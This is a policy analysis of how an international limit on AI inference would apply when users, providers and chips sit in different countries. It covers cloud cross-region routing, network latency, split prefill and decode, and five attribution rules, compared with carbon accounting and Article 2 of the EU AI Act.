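# AI inference across borders: how an international limit would treat foreign-served models, offshore fleets and rented compute

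## What an inference limit would restrict, and three ways around a border

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT uses computing power for training and for inference. During training, its developer runs a vast number of calculations on text, images and other data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. During inference, somebody runs the finished model on chips, which combine a question with the weights to produce an answer. Training ends after weeks or months, while inference happens every time anyone uses the model. An inference limit is a rule in an international agreement that caps the running of models or sets conditions on it.

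Such a rule binds only the states that accept it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a "party" as a state that has accepted a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a "third State", or non-party. A user in a party state can send a query to a model running on chips in a non-party state, and the answer looks the same wherever the chips are.

Few users own the necessary chips. Most have application programming interface (API) access, which means they send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model and receive answers without holding the weights or controlling the hardware. That company is the provider, and the chips and servers it uses to answer requests are its serving fleet. In compute rental, the customer instead pays a cloud company for remote control of chips and loads software it chooses, which may be a model whose weights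 it has downloaded. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the developer who trains a model, the company that serves it and the user who queries it are generally different actors, a separation that rules on training did not have to address. They can also be in different countries.

One reason to limit inference as well as training is that a model can do more when it computes for longer. A provider can have it draft many answers and pick the best, or reason at length before replying. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single pieces of arithmetic) of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference at inference. These round numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, favours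 halting the development of more capable AI. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the link between computing and capability as fairly well studied for a model's initial training but much less certain for inference, which leaves less evidence for setting an inference limit than for setting a training limit.

### What a limit could measure

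One option is to cap installed capacity, meaning the chips a company or country has available for serving models. The state would then have to count hardware. It could use the unit in US export controls, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that much of this literature uses as a reference point, performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,840. Reporting could follow *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would require each party to submit a register with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its larger chip clusters, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before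 moving chips.

Counting chips alone does not separate inference from training, because the same chip can train a model one week and serve it the next. A cap on serving capacity would have to cover all AI chips or include a check on how they are used. The MIRI draft mentions a physical check based on the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more data to pass between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections can serve models but cannot train them efficiently.

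A limit on the amount of use would count the computation performed, whoever owns the chips. The unit might be FLOP, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). The provider holds the records, which might have to be detailed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, describes a database in which each entry shows the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the model, the user, and whether the work was research, inference for customers or inference for the company's own staff. This would demand a lot from a company in a state's own jurisdiction, and it is not obvious how the state would get such records from a company abroad. The chips themselves could also measure use. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes chips that perform a licensed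 amount of inference and then need new permission from a remote "governor" to continue.

A limit could instead specify which models may run, rather than how much inference is allowed. The state would then need to know which model produced a given output and, for a forbidden model, where every copy of the weights is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this monitoring difficult because inspectors must know about all inference that takes place. The approach they find promising is to secure the weights so that they never leave one data centre, and to monitor that data centre closely. This cannot work for open-weight models, because their developers have already put the weights online for anyone to copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using such models if they were released before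 their treaty takes effect, and restrict only further training.

### What existing proposals contain

No international inference limit is in force, and the best-known domestic rules don't limit inference either. Ansari compared three regimes in September 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP; a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26 FLOP; and the UK has an emerging, non-statutory code with comparable benchmarks. None of the three addresses inference. The comparison doesn't cover every country, but it includes the regimes that other governments tend to look to.

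The first treaty drafts also focused on training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four name numerical thresholds, and only two of those put a hard cap on computing speed, the kind of cap that could restrict inference.

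The MIRI draft is the most detailed of the eight as a legal text, and it deliberately leaves inference uncapped. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and are monitored. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 by the drafters' figures. The ban therefore starts below the compute used to train some models already in use, but people could keep using those models. The draft defines a "training run" as a process that optimises a model's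 parameters, which excludes ordinary prompting, and the commentary lists running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of chips.

The agreement would still restrict inference indirectly. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The coalition's technical body could slow chips down to tell inference from training, and the coalition's executive council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Under the draft, the presumption is that exporters may not sell any AI chips to non-parties. Although not written as an inference limit, a cap on chip production would act as one after some years.

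Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain why they left out controls on inference. Such controls would take "more invasive measures", and it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing model is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They thought such work could go unmonitored because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing that research by much. They also write that governments must control inference as well as training once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm through inference. The case for leaving inference unrestricted therefore depends on a judgement about models that are now more than a year old. By the end of July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace "automated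 AI development", which is the use of inference to do AI research.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* goes further than MIRI on this point and proposes two hard caps. One limits the total computing behind any model output, including training, to 10^27 FLOP. The other limits the rate at which a system computes its outputs to 10^20 FLOP per second. Reporting duties would start at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. The essay's *Appendixes* define the rate as the computing used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model running inference steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster it runs on. At the H100's rated speed, the rate cap is equivalent to about 101,000 chips and the reporting threshold to about 1,000.

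This speed limit is hard to classify as a limit on either capacity or use. It applies to each AI system, understood as connected models and software, and does not restrict how many systems may run. On the natural reading, a provider could operate several unconnected clusters, each below the cap, and serve as many customers as it liked. That is consistent with Aguirre's aim of stopping a runaway to superintelligence, but it would do little for a government that wanted less inference overall. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for avoiding human extinction from AI, is the other proposal with a speed cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list its cap at 10^19 FLOP per second and its licensing threshold at 10^17, each a tenth of Aguirre's figure.

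Two proposals from 2026 deal with inference more directly, and one of their main ideas is to set a minimum for it rather than a maximum. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that US law require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 70%, to inference for outside customers, so that less remains for building stronger models. Dean and Larsen have a similar aim. In their worked example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Lifland and colleagues also propose a limit on which models may run, but only for AI research. A company could use a model for that purpose only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. They wrote these rules for domestic law but consider them promising for an international agreement too, with some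 changes.

So none of these schemes would give a country a quota of inference, and their strictest provisions on inference cover very large systems or the automation of research. One can analyse a treaty that rationed everyday use, but no draft of one exists.

The proposals also leave open who would enforce the limits. Aguirre assigns the two caps to "jurisdictions hosting AI systems", meaning the states where the chips are. In the same essay, developers register training runs with the authority that has jurisdiction over them, and a model's safety case needs approval from national authorities wherever people can use the model. Each of these could be developed into an attribution rule, which decides which state's limit a given request counts against. The choice of rule makes no difference when all the actors are in one country.

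### Three cases

Suppose Germany and the United States are parties to an agreement with an inference limit, and Brazil is not. An engineer at a firm in Munich types a question, and chips in a data centre in São Paulo compute the answer. Germany is the user's state and Brazil is the host state. The example does not yet specify who runs the model.

In the foreign-service case, a Brazilian company owns chips in São Paulo, runs its model on them and sells API access to anyone who pays. Brazil is both the provider's home state, where the company has its headquarters, and the state where the chips are located. The user is in Germany, and neither the provider nor the chips are in a state that is party to the limit.

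In the offshore-fleet case, the provider is a Californian company that used to serve its German customers from Virginia and has since moved its serving fleet to São Paulo. Its home state, the United States, is a party to the agreement. The engineer in Munich may notice no change. The move alone would not prove that the company intended to evade the limit, because cloud companies have other reasons to build abroad. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects American and allied cloud companies to gravitate towards places with cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous financial incentives. An inference limit at home would give them another reason to move.

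In the rented-chip case, the Munich firm runs the model itself. It rents chips in São Paulo from a Brazilian cloud company, loads an open-weight model onto them and lets its engineers query it. The firm is both provider and user, so Germany is both the provider's home state and the user's state. The Brazilian company supplies the machines but no AI service.

| Case | User's state | Host state | Provider's home state | Who runs the model |
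|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-service | Germany (party) | Brazil (non-party) | Brazil (non-party) | Brazilian AI company |
| Offshore-fleet | Germany (party) | Brazil (non-party) | United States (party) | US AI company |
| Rented-chip | Germany (party) | Brazil (non-party) | Germany (party) | The Munich firm itself |

If only host states apply the limit, as in Aguirre's wording of the caps, all three requests escape it because Brazil has no limit to apply. When restricted activity moves like this instead of stopping, it is called leakage. Aguirre concedes that changing location can usually get around a local ban on developing a technology, and gives this as the reason for an international agreement. The agreement removes the problem among its parties, but restricted activity can still move to Brazil.

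## Where a request is answered, and why distance matters little

The engineer in Munich has little say in which country's chips produce an answer. The application's developer, the cloud company and the provider's software each narrow down the location, and the software may send the next request to a different country.

### From the device to the chips and back

When the engineer presses Enter, the application encrypts the question and sends it to the provider's internet address. The application's developer, not the engineer, chose the model, the provider and any geographical setting. The request arrives at a gateway, an ordinary server without AI chips that checks the customer's account and passes the request on. Large services run gateways in many places, and the network normally directs each user to a nearby one, perhaps in Frankfurt for a user in Munich. The request has not yet left Germany,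 but the gateway's location does not show where the AI chips are.

Behind the gateway, software called a load balancer distributes requests among the provider's chips, and this usually determines the country where a request is answered. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with at least one load balancer in each region, meaning a group of data centres in one area. The load balancer uses local chips when they have room. Otherwise it forwards the request to a load balancer in another region, which picks the machine there. *KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes a more ambitious system that compares machines in every region for each request and picks the one likely to finish soonest. Its score accounts for the queue at each machine, the network distance, and whether the machine has already processed the same opening text for somebody else, but not for national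 borders. The researchers tested it with 14 copies of a model spread over three continents.

The chosen chips then work in two stages. In prefill, they process the whole prompt and store the intermediate results in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. In decode, they use that cache to generate the answer one token at a time. Most chat services send each token back through the gateway as soon as it is generated, so the text appears gradually on the screen.

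Providers have a good reason to send requests abroad even without an inference limit. People use AI mostly during the day, so chips in any one region are busy for some hours and idle for others. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations that Xia and colleagues analysed, the load within single regions varied over the day by a factor of between 2.9 and 33. The combined load of five regions varied by a factor of only 1.29. They calculated that buying enough chips for the combined peak would cost 40.5% less than equipping each region for its own peak, and their working system cut total serving costs by 25%. This approach did not suit web pages, because a server typically prepares one in tens of milliseconds and sending the request to another continent could take longer than that.

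### What cloud customers can choose

Cross-border routing is already an ordinary product. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells it through Bedrock, a service for calling models from many developers, and Microsoft sells it through Foundry, the equivalent on its Azure cloud. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, describes a setting that customers can change for each request.

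| Service | Widest option | Narrower options | Stated price difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | Any supported commercial region worldwide | One geography, such as the US or EU | Global routing about 10% cheaper |
| Microsoft Foundry | Any Azure region | A "data zone" or a single region | Varies by model |
| Anthropic API | Any available geography (the default) | US only | US only costs 1.1 times the standard price |

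Microsoft charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with global routing, and $11 and $55 when the work stays in the United States. Mistral's *Regional inference* lists the same 10% surcharge for keeping requests to the French company's models in the EU or the United States.

These surcharges are small, but they are what a customer pays to opt out while most others stay in the shared pool. Closing off every region would probably cost more. If pooling saves 25%, as in the experiment by Xia and colleagues, giving it up would raise costs by a third.

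On Amazon Bedrock, the developer picks the "source region" where the call enters, and AWS picks the "destination region" where the model runs, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. Until September 2025, both regions had to be in the same broad geography. AWS then removed that restriction for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, as announced in *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). By August 2026, global routing also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, according to *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). The price depends on the source region, wherever the model runs, and AWS may use regions the customer never switched on.

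A company can forbid global routing for its own staff by blocking requests whose region is "unspecified". AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that the permission check gives this value for a global request, so a rule that blocks named regions does not catch it. The countries where a global request might run can change without any action by the customer. AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* explains that the global list of destinations grows as AWS opens regions, while the list for a geographic option never changes. The same guide includes a log entry from October 2025 for a request that entered in Zurich and ran in Spain.

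The narrower options don't match national borders very well either. In May 2026 Microsoft's EU data zone included regions in Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, and the company has since added a zone for Asia-Pacific. A zone would match the list of parties to an inference agreement only by coincidence. A customer can pin many models to a single Azure region, and so to one country, though the choice of models and the throughput may be limited. New models come to global deployments first.

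Developers also can't tell where a model runs from the address they call. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a user who found that the European deployment of Claude had an address in Sweden but a global deployment type, so the model could run anywhere. Microsoft offered no European data zone for Claude at the time. Rules about data storage don't help much, because companies treat storage separately from processing. Microsoft, for example, keeps stored data in the geography the customer selected even when it processes the prompt elsewhere.

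### Delay and bandwidth

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. Munich and São Paulo are just under 10,000 km apart, so a signal on a direct fibre would take about 50 milliseconds each way, or 100 milliseconds for a round trip. Real cables take detours, and equipment along the way adds delay. Xia and colleagues put the delay between distant regions at up to 200 milliseconds.

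A provider takes much longer to write an answer than the network delay lasts. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer of several paragraphs takes 10 seconds, and a 100-millisecond round trip makes it 1% longer. The delay occurs only once, before the first word appears, because the provider sends later tokens without waiting for a reply. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, assumes answers of 1,024 tokens at 40 tokens per second. Each takes nearly 26 seconds to write, so even a 200-millisecond delay adds less than 1%.

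Distance delays an AI agent more than a single request, because an agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Suppose an agent in Munich makes 1,000 calls to a model in São Paulo, each of which has to wait for the previous answer. The round trips add 100 seconds in total. If each call takes 5 seconds of computing, the delay adds less than 2 minutes to an 83-minute task. If each call takes only 1 second, the delay adds 10%, which a user might notice. The developer can then move the agent's program to a server next to the model in São Paulo, so that only the instruction and the result cross the Atlantic.

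Text also needs very little bandwidth. At 50 tokens per second and about 5 bytes per token, one answer needs 2,000 bits per second, and a million simultaneous answers need 2 gigabits per second. Dunant, a Google cable that has linked Virginia and France since 2021, has a design capacity of 250 terabits per second, so the million answers would use less than 0.001% of it. In practice, services add formatting and addressing data to each token. If that raised the total to 200 bytes per token, the answers would need 80 gigabits per second, or about 0.03% of the cable's capacity.

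Prompts can be much longer than answers. In the workload that *Prefill-as-a-Service* uses, the average prompt has about 27,000 tokens, 26 times as many as the answer. Sending those prompts as plain text for the million users would take a little over 50 gigabits per second, still a negligible share of one cable's capacity.

The chips would be far harder to provide. The same study estimates that 96 Nvidia chips of two types could handle 3.24 such requests per second, or about 83 answers in progress at any moment. At that rate, a million simultaneous answers would take about 1.2 million chips. This workload needs many chips because the prompts are long and the model is large, and many services need fewer per user. But a country could import the output of a very large serving fleet without visibly straining its international connections.

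Voice conversation tolerates less delay. The International Telecommunication Union has long advised keeping the one-way delay on telephone calls below about 150 milliseconds, and people in conversation often reply within about 200 milliseconds of each other. A model has to do its processing within that gap. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a small model on a modest chip needs about 300 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt. Adding 200 milliseconds of network delay would lengthen the pause by two thirds.

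Interactive video has a similar problem. At 30 frames per second, a 100-millisecond round trip makes the picture respond to the user three frames late. A high-definition stream of 5 megabits per second also uses as much bandwidth as 2,500 bare text streams, and a million such video streams would fill 2% of Dunant's capacity. A film that a model generates in advance would use the same bandwidth, but the delay would hardly matter.

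For large uploads, the main constraint is how much network capacity the customer can afford. Sending 100 terabytes of recordings over a dedicated 10-gigabit connection takes about 22 hours. A firm that wants a model to examine such an archive once may prefer chips nearby, while a firm that will query it for years can copy it abroad and leave it there.

Even these exceptions tie the work only to a region, not to a particular state. AWS gives typical delays from Zurich of 7 milliseconds to Frankfurt and 29 milliseconds to Spain. A voice service for users in Munich might work badly from São Paulo but well from Zurich. If one well-connected neighbouring state stayed outside the agreement, distance would do little to limit even services that need a quick response.

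### Requests with more than one place of inference

The discussion so far has assumed that each request is processed on one set of chips in one country. This fits most inference today, but providers can already divide the work on a request so that it has no single location.

**Processing a prompt in one country and writing the answer in another**

Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decode depends more on how quickly chips can read their memory, so different chips suit the two stages. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes running them on separate groups of chips as the industry standard, and names DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among the services that do it. Both groups are normally in the same data centre, because the KV cache has to move between them and can be very large. *Lynx* (2026) gives the example of a 23.5-gigabyte cache, which takes about two seconds to cross a 100-gigabit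 connection.

Newer model designs shrink the cache. In a conventional model, every layer keeps data about every token of the prompt. "Hybrid" models do this in only a few layers, and the other layers keep a fixed-size record however long the prompt is. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how fast a group of eight chips produced cache data for prompts of 32,000 tokens. The rate was about 60 gigabits per second for a conventional model, MiniMax-M2.5, and 4.7 for a hybrid one, MiMo-V2-Flash.

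The researchers then worked out what this would allow for their own trillion-parameter hybrid model. One cluster of 32 H200 chips would process long prompts. Another, with 64 H20s, would process short prompts and write all the answers. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with less computing power than the H200. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would join the two clusters. In the best arrangement, the H200s processed prompts with more than about 19,400 new tokens, which made up half of all requests, and the transfers used only 13 gigabits per second. Throughput was 54% higher than with 96 H20s alone, but about 15% higher when the two systems cost the same. The researchers calculated these results from measured chip speeds rather than by serving live customers, and they don't say that the clusters were in different countries.

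Their figures suggest that an international version could work. The cache for a 32,000-token prompt is about 700 megabytes, which would take 60 milliseconds to cross an uncongested 100-gigabit connection. A distance of 10,000 km would add another 50 milliseconds. Processing the prompt takes 1.84 seconds, so the transfer would add little to the wait. The provider would have to pay for a steady long-distance connection, but it could combine fast chips in one country with slower chips in another.

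Suppose chips in São Paulo process a long prompt and chips in Frankfurt write the answer. The prompts the study sent to the H200s averaged 44,000 new tokens, compared with 1,024 tokens for the answer. A model does at least roughly as much arithmetic for a token it reads as for one it writes, so about 98% of the FLOP would happen in Brazil. Chip time is split more evenly, with about 20 GPU-seconds in Brazil and 12 in Germany. If a limit counted only the tokens a model writes, all of this inference would count as taking place in Germany. A treaty that refers to "the place of inference" would have to specify which of these measures it uses.

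An agent can run in one country and call models in others. A Munich firm might hire an agent whose program runs on a server in São Paulo and calls one model in India and another in Canada. The server in São Paulo needs no AI chips, because the program only passes text between the models and other software. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, already lists the region where its service runs separately from the region where an outside company's model processes the data. Services connected to a model can also run in a different country from the model. Anthropic warns that its US-only setting does not affect connected services such as Slack or Google Drive, which may process data outside the United States.

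In this example, the German authorities could at most see traffic between Munich and São Paulo, and no inference took place in either city. The Indian provider would see a customer in São Paulo and might never learn that the instruction came from Germany. One instruction could lead to hundreds of model calls, and with global routing each could run in a different country. An attribution rule based on the user's location would require the agent's operator to pass that location along.

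A company with 100,000 documents to summarise by morning can submit them as one batch job. Microsoft's Global Batch service costs half as much as its ordinary global service, has a 24-hour target for completion, and may use any Azure region. With a deadline that long, network delay hardly matters, and a provider can use chips wherever it is night and demand is low. The documents might pass through ten countries, but the customer would see only one job in their own country. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes batches that stay within one geography but still run across several regions and deliver their output files to the source region.

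A provider can attach a location to each request in a batch. Anthropic lets customers choose either "us" or "global" for each one, and its API can report where the inference ran. Those categories are coarse, but the company must know the location more precisely to route the work. An inference limit could require a location for each model call instead of one for the whole job, if states had some way to check the provider's records.

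## Which state's limit a request counts against

The parties to an inference limit would have to agree which state's limit each model call counts against, even if every provider kept a perfect record of where the chips were, which company ran the model and where the user was. This attribution rule determines how much inference falls outside the agreement and what companies and users gain by moving. It is a bookkeeping rule and does not settle which state is legally responsible for a breach.

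International law does not settle which state's limit a request counts against. A state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, and may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the host state, the operator's home state and the users' state may therefore all claim authority over the same data centre.

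### Five candidate rules

The host-state rule counts a request against the state where the chips that answer it are located. These chips sit in buildings that draw a lot of power, so the host state can find and inspect them without knowing anything about the users. However, a company can escape the rule by moving its chips to a state outside the agreement.

The home-state rule counts a request against the state where the company that runs the model, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Moving chips to another country doesn't change which state that is, and the home state can demand the company's records wherever the chips are. The rule would considerably increase the United States' share. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on US soil. In their dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, collected up to the third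 quarter of 2024, US companies operate 48% by investment value. If investment tracks capacity and US companies run everything in the United States, they operate about 76% of the world's capacity (54% plus 48% of the remaining 46%). This figure is only a rough guide to the rule's effect, because a data centre's operator often rents its chips to the company that runs the model. The dataset also includes planned projects, and the operator is not identified for 36% of the investment value.

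The home-state rule does not cover foreign companies, however. If a limit makes American services scarce or expensive, customers can switch to a company based in a non-party, and investors can start new ones there. Headquarters are also easier to move than data centres, although a test based on the ultimate parent, like the one in US chip-export rules, at least prevents a company from escaping through a foreign subsidiary.

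A user-state rule counts a request against the limit of the state where the person or organisation making it is located. It treats domestic and foreign providers alike, so a provider doesn't gain customers by being outside the agreement. But identifying the user's state depends on the provider's records, which may not show where the user is. The agreement would also have to define the user's location when an employee of a multinational firm works in one country and uses an account that an office in another country pays for.

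The output-use rule counts a request against the state where somebody uses the answer. For an ordinary chat, this is the user's state. But if a consultancy in São Paulo has a model write a report for a client in Munich, the request counts against Germany's limit rather than Brazil's. The rule therefore covers imports of finished AI work as well as direct calls. Its weakness is that often nobody knows, when the model answers, where the output will be used, and a single output, such as a program, could later be used in many countries.

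A chip-origin rule would count a request against the state that the chips came from. Very few countries make advanced AI chips, so this rule could cover data centres in non-parties that have no other connection to the agreement. It would first need a definition of origin, since Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. Even with a definition, the state of origin would have to answer for years of use by buyers it cannot observe, and most of the world's inference would count against one or two countries. Origin seems better suited to the conditions of a chip sale than to a daily count of requests.

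### One day's requests under each rule

This invented example shows the effect of the rules. States A and B are parties to the agreement, and state N is not. Company A has its headquarters in A, and Company N has its headquarters in N. Amounts are in billions of tokens a day, and each of the last three columns shows whose limit the requests count against.

| Provider, users and chips | Tokens | Host rule | Home-state rule | User rule |
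|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A serves users in A from chips in A | 60 | A | A | A |
| Company A serves users in A from chips in N | 30 | Uncounted | A | A |
| Company A serves users in N from chips in A | 20 | A | A | Uncounted |
| Company A serves users in B from chips in A | 15 | A | A | B |
| Company N serves users in A from chips in N | 10 | Uncounted | Uncounted | A |
| **Total against A** | | **95** | **125** | **100** |
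| **Total against B** | | **0** | **0** | **15** |
| **Uncounted** | | **40** | **10** | **20** |

The total is 135. The host rule counts 60 + 20 + 15 = 95 against A's limit and misses the 30 + 10 = 40 that run on chips in N. The home-state rule counts 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 against A's limit and misses only Company N's 10. The user rule counts 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 against A's limit and 15 against B's, and misses the 20 that go to users in N.

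The home-state rule misses the fewest tokens in this example only because Company N is small. If Company N sold 50 billion tokens a day to users in A instead of 10 billion, the home-state rule would miss 50 billion and the user rule would still miss 20 billion. A government choosing a rule would therefore want to know how large the non-party's own AI companies are, and how large they could become once the limit gave them an advantage.

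Each rule also gives people a different reason to change their behaviour. Under the host rule, Company A could move the chips behind the first 60 to N. A's count would fall from 95 to 35 and the uncounted amount would rise from 40 to 100, although nobody's use of AI had changed. Under the home-state rule, A's count would fall from 125 to 35 if users in A switched all 90 of the tokens they get from Company A to Company N, again with no change in how much AI they use. The user rule gives Company A no reason to move its chips, but it places no limit on the company's sales to users in N. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the parties are worried about AI replacing workers at home, they may not mind exports. If they are worried about anyone using AI to build something dangerous, a user in N is as much of a concern as a user in A.

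The rules also divide the burden differently between the parties. B's users consume 15 billion tokens a day, all of which count against A under the host and home-state rules. The agreement between A and B would then give A an odd incentive to stop its companies from serving B.

The table leaves out the output-use and chip-origin rules. The output-use rule gives the same figures as the user rule if everyone uses the answers in the state where they ask for them. But if 5 billion of the 20 billion tokens for users in N go into reports for clients in A, the output-use rule counts 105 billion against A and leaves 15 billion uncounted. If companies in A made all the chips, the chip-origin rule would count all 135 billion against A.

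The parties could instead count a request against every party it is linked to through its chips, provider or user. All five flows are linked to A, so none is missed and A's count is 135. The 15 for users in B also count against B, so they are counted twice and the total is 150. If the parties had agreed a combined cap of 135, they would exceed it by 11% without running any extra inference.

### How countries count carbon emissions

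Governments have faced much the same choice with greenhouse gases, and some of them keep several accounts at once. In guidance updated in October 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics, or ONS, compares three for the UK:

| Account | What it includes | Closest rule for inference | UK emissions in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Emissions within UK borders, whoever causes them | Host state | 384 million tonnes |
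| Residence | Emissions by UK residents and UK-registered businesses, at home or abroad | Provider's home state | 480 million tonnes |
| Footprint | Emissions from producing what the UK consumes, wherever they occur | User's state | 699 million tonnes |

The footprint is 82% larger than the territorial figure for the same country and year. Between 1990 and 2023, territorial emissions roughly halved, while the footprint fell by 24%. The ONS suggests this difference may be partly because Britain moved from manufacturing to services and relied more on imports. Under the host rule, a country could likewise report falling inference while buying more of it from abroad.

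Residence accounts don't exactly match the rules for inference. They follow where a business is registered, so the UK's figure would normally exclude emissions from a British company's separately registered Brazilian subsidiary. A home-state rule based on the ultimate parent would count the subsidiary's inference against the UK's limit.

Britain uses the territorial account, which leaves out imports, for its legally binding target of net zero by 2050 and for the inventories it reports to the United Nations. One advantage is that the government can publish provisional territorial figures a few months after the end of the year, whereas the footprint takes three years because it has to trace emissions through foreign supply chains. The UK government's *UK and England's Carbon Footprint Summary of Methods 2026* (2026) explains that consumption accounts usually allocate emissions to final consumers.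 Applied to inference, this would end the output-use rule's chain at the final consumer. If a Munich firm had a model design a pump and sold the pump in Brazil, the inference would count against Brazil. But this would require something like trade statistics for the AI work that goes into every product, which nobody collects.

Electricity is a closer comparison than goods, because it too arrives over a cable and looks the same wherever it was made. The secretariat of the UN's climate convention, the UNFCCC (1996), saw two workable ways to count emissions from electricity that one country generates and another uses. The generating country could count all the emissions, which required only data that countries already had but left the consuming country responsible for none of them. Or the importer could add the emissions to its account and the exporter subtract them, once both had agreed on the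 amount. The secretariat saw no obvious way for an importer to work out the figure alone. Applied to inference, the second option would let A and B transfer the 15 billion tokens between their accounts by agreement, but N keeps no account and has no duty to supply the figures for the 40 billion that run on its chips.

Governments never agreed on which country should count the emissions from international flights and shipping. The same UNFCCC note lists eight options for aviation, including counting the fuel where the airline buys it, against the airline's own country, or against the passenger's country of origin. Each had a drawback that would carry over to inference. Airlines could fill up in another country to avoid a fuel tax, merge, or change the country where they are based. The secretariat considered the options based on passengers or individual journeys less practical, mainly because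 of the data they required. The eventual compromise, as the UNFCCC explains elsewhere, was that countries report fuel for international transport separately and leave it out of their national totals, so the emissions count against no country.

That gap was small at first, because international aviation produced only about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990. In the invented example, 75 of the 135 billion tokens, or 56%, cross a border between the user and the chips, so a treaty that postponed cross-border inference would omit most of the inference it was meant to limit.

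Carbon accounting also differs from an inference limit in that a request's emissions depend on where it runs, which favours the host rule for carbon. *GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026) proposes a method for calculating the emissions of a single cross-border request based on the electricity at the site that serves it. In one hypothetical case, an American customer served from a site in western China with clean power would cause 88% lower emissions than one served locally. Moving a request can therefore cut emissions, but it does not reduce the amount of inference.

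### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

The EU took a different approach in its AI Act and did not choose a single connection. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* lists several groups that the law covers, and any one of the connections is enough:

- Point (a) covers providers that put AI systems into service or on the market in the EU, or place general-purpose models on its market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country".
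- Point (b) covers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, if they are established or located in the EU.
- Point (c) covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

None of these points mentions the location of the chips. Point (a) covers the Brazilian company that sells API access to Munich, and it covers the Californian company both before and after it moves its fleet to São Paulo. The Munich firm that rents chips in Brazil is a deployer in the EU under point (b). Point (c) could cover the São Paulo consultancy that uses AI to write a report for a German client, even if the consultancy offers no AI product in Europe.

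Point (c) is the nearest thing in force to an output-use rule, but the Act does not define how much use in the EU is enough. Its preamble refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", which would exclude a provider whose customer unexpectedly forwards an answer to Europe. However, the word "intended" does not appear in point (c). Point (c) also applies only to AI systems, meaning finished applications. A company that offers only a general-purpose model comes under the Act by placing the model on the EU market.

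The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Its *General FAQ* defines the phrase as making a model first available in the EU, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains the model. The definition expressly covers companies established outside the EU. It can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A foreign developer can state clearly that its model may not be distributed or used in the EU. If it does, and another company then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, that company takes on the provider's duties for the model.

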